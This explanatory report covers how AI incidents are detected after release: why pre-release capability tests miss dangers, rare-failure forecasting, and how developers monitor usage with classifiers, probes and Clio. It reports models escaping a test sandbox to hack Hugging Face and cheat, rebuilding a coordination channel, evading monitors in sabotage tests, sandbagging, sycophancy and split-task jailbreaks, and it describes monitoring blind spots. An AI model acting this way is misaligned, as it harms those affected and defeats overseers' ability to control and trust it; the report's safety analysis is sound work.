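# Detecting AI incidents after release when safety tests miss a dangerous capability

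## What is incident detection, and what is it a fallback for?

Incident detection means noticing that an AI system already in use has caused harm, or that someone has used it to try to cause harm. It matters most for large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write software, explain laboratory methods and operate a computer for hours at a stretch. Companies test these models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and incident detection is the fallback for what those tests miss. Other industries have long relied on something similar. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps monitoring the effects of medicines in use, and can add a warning label or take a product off the market.

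A person can misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can also do damage that nobody asked for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens with an example. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. Because a model can do harm while only its developer is running it, "deployment" has to include use inside the company as well as release to the public.

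### How a model reaches its users

Most large developers follow a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. Each threshold is based on a threat model, a detailed account of how an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping someone build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or speeding up AI research.

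The sequence begins with a developer forecasting what its next model will be able to do, so that it has time to prepare. OpenAI did this for biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching a threshold and it described the protections it was building. Such forecasts are rough. In an October 2024 entry in the change log of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions across the sixfold scale-up it was using at the time as a safety margin.

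Capability evaluations come next. They test whether a model can do something dangerous. A good evaluation requires elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. They refine the instructions, allow repeated attempts, and add scaffolding, the surrounding code and tools that let a model act in many steps. Testers do not always go far enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model under test may have less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will later give it.

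GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the remaining steps. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the top threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the lower threshold, High, and during development as well for Critical models. It therefore paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company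 also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks that summer.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. While working through the new version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials supervised by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying machine.

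Few comparisons with a threshold are this clear. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had passed one of its thresholds, for automated AI research, had become increasingly difficult and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also says in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

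The developer then chooses safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still got through, so refusal alone is not enough. OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are automated filters that label a conversation or action as suspicious or not. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless activity (a false positive), and OpenAI warned users that this would stall some legitimate work.

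Deployment followed in stages from 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful cyber abilities. The last step is monitoring. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, that it would monitor all outside use in which Astra works with tools. It also disclosed that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in tests where staff told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

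### Uplift

Much of this testing tries to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them. A model that recites a textbook chapter on toxins gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, but one that works out why that person's experiment keeps failing may give a good deal. CSIS compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder. Everyone already has some rungs, such as training, money or equipment, and CSIS asks how many the model adds and whether the person now has enough to cause the harm.

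Measured uplift depends heavily on which stage of the work an experiment tests. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds differ from chances, so if one in five of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over one in two of the AI group did. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step procedure. The models in that trial dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger ones now in use. Together, the studies show that writing a plan and carrying it out are separate obstacles, and that a model can help with one without helping with the other.

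The baseline for comparison also matters. OpenAI compares help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds uses the example of a world whose best AI models date from 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look harmless beside the one before it. Ziosi and colleagues stress that evaluations establish what a model can do, but risk also depends on who will use it, for what purpose, and what obstacles they face.

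### Dangers that appear only after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for a fallback in *Deployment corrections*. They argued that some catastrophic risks will come to light only once a model is in use, for two reasons. First, the assessment before release may miss a danger that already exists, for instance because it arises only when the model interacts with real adversaries and other systems. Second, the model may become more capable after release. People find ways to get more out of it by connecting it to tools, building agents around it or automating the writing of its prompts, and developers also ship small updates that may not go through the full round of tests. These improvements can arrive much faster than a new model, which takes months to build.

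Their example is an imaginary Company A. After its model has been in safe commercial use for a long time, the company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. The change looks trivial, but the old limit had been cutting off home-made agents a few minutes into every hour. Without it the agents become practical, start-ups sell them, and adoption spreads. Company A then learns from the press that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that others are using them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. It responds by restoring the hourly limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers. This is a deployment correction, a restriction on a model already in use, which can range from banning one user to withdrawing the model altogether.

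The scenario is invented, and the real incidents that O'Brien and colleagues could cite in 2023 were mild. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. The point about change is still hard to dispute, since a test can only cover the model and tools that exist when it is run.

Many developers plan to repeat their tests after release. METR found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations both before and after deployment, and Anthropic has committed to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Repeated testing helps when a model has grown more capable since release, but it helps much less with a danger that the evaluators never thought to look for, because the same tests will miss it again.

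O'Brien and colleagues also limit their proposal to models whose developer controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer seeing how they are used, so most of the restrictions would be unenforceable.

When harm does follow, bad testing is often not the whole explanation. Perhaps nobody measured the capability, but the developer may also have known about it and had a safeguard fail, or someone may have seen a warning and not acted on it. Better evaluations would help only in the first case. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have involved a neglected warning. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had begun coordinating exploits over shared infrastructure weeks earlier. OpenAI discovered this when the coordination caused an outage. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had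 rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate.

### Incidents, near misses and precursors

An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system caused harm or someone used it to try to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they disagree about whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only events that led to actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged "near harm". A failed attack that used a model could therefore appear in one record but not another.

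A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is a smaller or failed event of the same kind as a feared catastrophe that could warn of it. Suppose we fear an AI-assisted attack that cuts off electricity to a whole region. If criminals use a model to shut down one small utility, that is both an incident and a precursor. If an AI agent with access to the control system issues a shutdown command by mistake and an engineer cancels it, that is a near miss. A wave of AI-written romance scams may include thousands of incidents, but none is a precursor to an attack on the grid, so a large number of incidents is not by itself a warning.

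The AI field compares worst with older fields in how it handles near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically as part of detecting danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Speed matters as well as coverage, because nobody can start correcting a problem until someone recognises it for what it is. The detection delay is the time from the first harmful or suspicious act to that recognition.

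### What there is to observe

Ziosi and colleagues, building on Stein and colleagues, sort the information available after release into three kinds. One kind, model integration and usage data, shows which companies have built a model into their products, in which sectors and countries, and how heavily they use it. Much of this data is held by the host, the company whose computers run the model, which may not be the developer. Microsoft, for example, has hosted models from the French company Mistral.

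Application usage data show what people and agents do with the model in a particular product, and include conversation logs, records of an agent's actions and user complaints. When somebody practises Spanish in Duolingo Max, a language-learning service that runs on an OpenAI model, Duolingo receives the data. The host also processes the data, though customers often expect it to respect their privacy and not look at them.

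Impact and incident data describe effects in the world and come from news reports, public databases, surveys and field studies. Nobody owns this information the way a company owns its logs, and readers often can't tell from any single report which model was involved or what it contributed.

Integration data, usage logs and reports of harm differ mainly in when they can help catch dangerous use. Integration data seldom expose an attack, but they indicate how far the damage could spread. Usage logs can reveal an attempt while it is under way, and reports mostly arrive after the harm is done. Stein and colleagues argue that the value of these sources comes from combining them, so that an investigator can trace a reported harm back to the use that produced it and choose a safeguard accordingly. In practice, the data are scattered. Ziosi and colleagues describe company disclosure as limited and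 incident reporting as largely voluntary. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the logs may never leave it.

Incident databases favour events that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and even a complete record would cover only what has already happened. A developer that discovers a capability through its harmful use can act only against later uses. This is tolerable if the first use is a fraud against one bank, because the developer can then ban the culprits, tighten its filters and warn other banks. But if the first use is the release of an engineered pathogen, the developer learns of the capability from the catastrophe itself. Watching for harm is therefore a useful fallback only where the first harms observed are smaller than the one feared. Failed or unfinished attempts can provide earlier evidence, provided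 that somebody is in a position to see them and that preparations for a great harm look different from ordinary work in the logs.

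## Why do forecasts and release tests miss dangerous capabilities?

The more that release tests miss, the more is left for incident detection to catch. Testers with more time and money would find some of the missed capabilities. No test a developer could run before release would find the rest, because they depend on threats nobody has thought of or on what users later do with the model.

### What a failed test proves

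A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with different instructions, different tools or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability and never an upper one. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything a model can do, so they can't say how far its ability exceeds that bound.

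One example is GPT-4 Turbo, once OpenAI's leading model. When it was first tested on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software tools it works with. The model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If OpenAI had set a capability threshold at 50%, the model would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second.

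### Threats nobody tested for

Testers also have to decide what to look for. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design a stand-in task for each, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold back release or further training if it can. If a danger is missing from the list, no one tests for it, and the results look the same as if the danger did not exist.

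In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, models began coordinating exploits while working on training tasks that were impossible by mistake. Nobody had told them to attack anything, according to the timeline that CSIS cites. An ordinary test of hacking skill gives a model a target and measures whether it can break in, so it would not cover models that start hacking on their own to get around a broken task.

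A better-documented case involves a model's manner rather than a dangerous capability. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favorable evaluation and trial results. Users complained within days, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

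Nobody had measured ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI had disregarded a warning from its own testers. It still found out quickly, because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery and had no reason to keep quiet about it. Someone who discovers a dangerous capability may want to use it, and would then have a reason not to report it.

### Tasks that stand in for real ones

Evaluators cannot release a pathogen to test whether a model would help someone release one, so they use substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* states that failure at a substitute task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task in order to do the dangerous one. Suppose testers fear an attack on a hospital network and check whether a model can write code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's software. Failure would not rule out an attack, because a criminal could still use the model to write a convincing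 email that tricks an administrator into giving up a password.

Substitutes can also exaggerate what a model can do. METR's *Notes* (2026), a series of informal research updates, describes a review of code that recent AI agents wrote for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of it. Similarly, in the study of virus protocols and the laboratory trial described earlier, help with writing a plan did not carry over into finished laboratory work. A test that exaggerates may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which is a less serious mistake than missing a danger.

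The choice of test subjects also affects what a study can detect. Both of those biology studies measured what a model adds for people with little training. CSIS also describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, to draft thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. A novice could not have repeated the work, because it took expert staff, specially adapted models and a great deal of laboratory screening. A developer can learn very little from a trial with novices about what AI adds for a laboratory that already has these resources.

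### What users add later

O'Brien and colleagues warned that a model can become more capable after release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as connecting it to a web browser or having it choose among many draft answers, and estimated how much they improve performance. It compared the techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance on a benchmark as much as training with five times the computing power would.

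Most of the techniques scored above 5 and several above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Turning it into an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
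| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second, trained model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the gains were also confined to one kind of task. The low costs are more worrying, because a great many organisations could afford to improve a model like GPT-4, while very few could afford to train one. The computing that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000.

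Browsing and step-by-step reasoning are now standard features, so testers routinely include them, but large gains on top of base models have continued. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, the skill taught in the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI did that training itself, so it could test the result before release. But when a model's files are public, outsiders with enough computing power can train it further, and the original developer may never see the resulting model.

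### Split requests and recognised tests

A typical evaluation judges one model's answers to one request at a time, but someone planning harm can divide the work so that no single answer looks dangerous. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model with good safety training, and the easy but malicious parts to a weak model that would not refuse. The pair produced hacking scripts and deliberately flawed code far more often than either model did alone. Testing the strong model by itself would not have exposed the problem, because its answers were harmless on their own. Splitting a task also works across several conversations with one model, or across accounts with different companies, where each company sees only part of the task.

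Models may also notice that they are in a test. In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task is an obvious temptation. However, a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of, say, hacking, and so lead its developer to apply weaker safeguards. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, produced a small example of this in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at multiplication after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

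### What ten thousand clean trials leave open

Even a well-designed test is tiny beside the use that follows it. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 requests of a certain kind and gets no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

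(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that upper bound, a billion similar requests would produce about 300,000 failures.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But even failure rates far below the limit matter. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of passing the 10,000-request test without a failure, and would then fail about 10,000 times in a billion requests. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion requests, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

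The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that real requests resemble the test requests, and that the graders notice every failure. In practice, these assumptions tend to fail in ways that make the ceiling too low. The developer learns much less from 10,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions than from 10,000 different questions. If graders miss half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. Attackers reuse and share the requests that work, so their requests are not random. However, a failure here means a single bad answer, and most people who receive one will do nothing harmful with it.

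### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Counting failures wastes information because it treats a request that would get a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries the same as one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the dangerous behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even if the developer has never seen the request produce that behaviour.

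Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the worst requests in the sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, suggests that the top of such a ranking often follows a regular pattern. If the pattern holds, the highest score to expect among n requests rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

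In a made-up example, the worst request in 100 succeeds one time in a million (10^6), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method's assumption it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 requests could easily have found no successes, yet someone among the first 100,000 users would have a prompt that works if they repeat it a few dozen times.

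To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk, which gives developers false confidence, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

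Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and they were right three times out of four.

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten is still much better than assuming a behaviour has zero probability because a test didn't find it. But the method depends on the test requests resembling the later ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, whereas forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The developer must also name a behaviour before estimating its probability,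 so the method doesn't help with threats that nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting the next model

Developers often start from pretraining loss when they forecast what their next model will be able to do. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss had long fallen at a steady pace. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the decline sped up sharply in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend at the start of 2026 would have expected the next year's fall in loss to take about seven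 years.

People disagree about how surprising this should have been. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information explains most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model from around March 2026 combined the results of two years of research. Even if gw is right, a forecaster who knows that a company has a backlog of ideas still can't tell when those ideas will start to work.

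The bend could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but he mentions a possible distortion from a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could blur the earlier trend without producing a turn in 2026.

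The bigger difficulty is predicting particular abilities from loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models became far more useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and traced this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed this acceleration. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two broad capability indices do not show the 2026 bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

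Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Even a perfect forecast of overall strength would not show when each ability will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

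Safety frameworks try to solve this by watching for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. A model will presumably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart object that developers can rarely show that the easier ability has to come first, or that the gap between the two is longer than the gap between tests. A single advance in training could produce both at once. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the abilities models already have are becoming harder to measure.

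### How far better tests narrow the gap

Many of these weaknesses have remedies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes limit evaluations, the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. This largely solves the problem of easy substitutes. It also helps people design tests that are easier to run. If a model must be able to pass one of these tests in order to pass the limit evaluation, then a model that fails it would fail the limit evaluation too.

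Karnofsky accepts that passing a controlled test does not necessarily mean a model increases real risk. But he argues that once a model passes the hardest practical test, called a limit evaluation, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability and act accordingly. That is a sensible response to a pass, but a failure shows only that the model failed under the test's conditions. Limit evaluations are also slow and expensive. They are already feasible for cyberattacks, and OpenAI came close to running one when it had Astra attack the real code of a browser. In biology, the closest equivalent so far is the laboratory trial with 153 participants.

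Stronger elicitation helps as well. To judge misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than attackers will, and a developer can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it specially for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work against amateurs but are much less sure about well-funded governments. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its files. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the model may find methods that no person would have tried.

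*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how testing effort affects the chance of detecting dangerous capabilities. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity and gives the tests at each level a sensitivity, which rises with their chance of detecting that an AI model has reached that level. The chance of missing that an AI model has crossed a threshold is then e⁻ˢ, where S is the total sensitivity across all levels between the threshold and the AI model's true position.

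If a model has reached 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, then S is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is about 8%. If the testers haven't built the harder tests, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, S falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive brings the chance of a miss back down to 9%, but only because some of those tests lie above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the level where testing drops off, the chance of a miss exceeded 80% no matter how good the easier tests were.

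The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers do not fall on one scale, but the practical advice is still sound. A developer should build tests for dangers beyond its threshold before it has a model that can pass them. Bova and colleagues also explain why this may not happen. Competition leaves little time for testing, and staff working to a deadline may dismiss the first alarming result as a false positive, so a danger can be missed even though the test detected it.

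If nobody has imagined a danger, the tests have zero sensitivity to it, and the formula gives a 100% chance of missing it however much the developer spends on other tests. Much the same is true of a danger that arises only from a tool that doesn't exist yet, or from a combination of models that no single company controls. More testing will reduce the errors that come from small samples and weak elicitation, but to detect these other dangers, the developer has to look for evidence in how people use the model.

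## How does a developer find dangerous use among millions of conversations?

No AI company has enough staff to read everything people write to its models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) puts the traffic at millions of messages a day. Developers therefore use software to search the messages first, and people review only the few accounts it flags. Anthropic has described its procedure in some detail. To see how it works, suppose a criminal opens a Claude account and spends three weeks preparing to break into a hospital's network.

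### From the first flag to a ban

The first sign of dangerous use will probably come from a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists several kinds, including general language models that follow written instructions about what to flag and models trained only for flagging. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not do. Under those rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with chemical weapons.

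A probe is a kind of filter that needs less computation. While a model reads a message, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small formula trained to detect from those numbers whether the message concerns, say, a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the formula. In the paper's experiments on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, probes lost accuracy on kinds of input that their training examples had not covered.

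*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Claude, in which a probe checks all traffic and a full classifier examines what the probe flags. A probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do, so the second stage corrects more of the first stage's errors.

A filter can block a single answer immediately, but a developer needs more evidence to make a decision about the person. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, someone who holds 100 of them has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more. A developer therefore learns much more from an account's whole record than from one alarm. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent,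 which understates the chance of repeated flags for some users. A person who teaches network security, for example, may set off the same filter every week.

When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer, the company summarised long records in layers so that a reviewer could see what a user's many small actions added up to. Anthropic used the summaries to identify users who seemed to be doing harm, and acted against them only if a review confirmed it. In the hospital example, a question about one brand of login software gives little reason for suspicion by itself, but it gives more if the same account has already asked for a list of the hospital's administrators.

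The criminal may also have several accounts, or work with other people who do. Similar use is one clue that accounts belong together. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found many accounts sending sexually explicit role-play requests with the same complicated prompt structure. Anthropic does not usually remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these because somebody was coordinating them.

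Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that human investigators then review the activity to understand what the person was doing and how, and try to identify who is behind it if the evidence allows. Besides Anthropic's own filters, they get leads from intelligence partners and public sources. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it paid rewards to people who reported jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists reports from users as another source. A security firm that found traces of Claude in the hospital's systems could therefore prompt an investigation before any filter flagged the activity.

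If the investigators confirm the misuse, Anthropic bans the accounts. It may also share what it has learned with authorities and other companies, a practice mentioned in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Finally, it adds a new detection rule so that similar misuse triggers an alarm sooner. For example, after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour it had found.

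These methods work best for dangers that someone has already described. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that detect hacking, and says that extending them to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests. The paper's future goal is a probe that a person could redirect by typing a description of the behaviour to detect. This would make new rules much quicker to write, but someone would still have to think of each rule.

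### How Clio finds uses that nobody has named

Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to show what people do with Claude without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and the task the user wanted done. It leaves out private details.
2. Another program turns each description of a task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
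3. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It starts with a set of central points, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Clio arranges the thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings, and analysts browse them on a map. They can colour the map by, for example, how often Claude refused.

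In ordinary use, analysts see only the titles, summaries and statistics. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a small group could identify someone. A model then checks each remaining summary for private information. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, the model grades each summary from 1, if it contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, if it contains only general details.

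Grouping can reveal uses that no classifier was built to detect. Clio groups similar conversations whatever their topic, and a person then decides whether a group looks worrying. Grouping can also expose a pattern that is invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and broke no rule, so a filter that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the pattern. Staff examined the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it.

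Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects surprises. After an October 2024 release let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of those sessions because it did not believe its earlier testing had covered every risk. It did the same with political conversations before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

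The election result is fairly typical of what Tamkin and colleagues report. Spam, explicit role-play and the unauthorised resale of access to Claude were familiar kinds of abuse. Clio usefully found forms of them that the existing filters had missed, but none of the published cases involved a previously unknown dangerous capability. The main reason to think Clio could find one is the way it works.

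The accuracy tests leave the same question open. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers had generated those conversations from a list of topics, so the test shows that Clio can sort common subjects but provides little evidence that it can sort rare, disguised ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because one conversation does not form a group. For the same reason, a hundred criminals who each do something different could remain scattered among harmless conversations.

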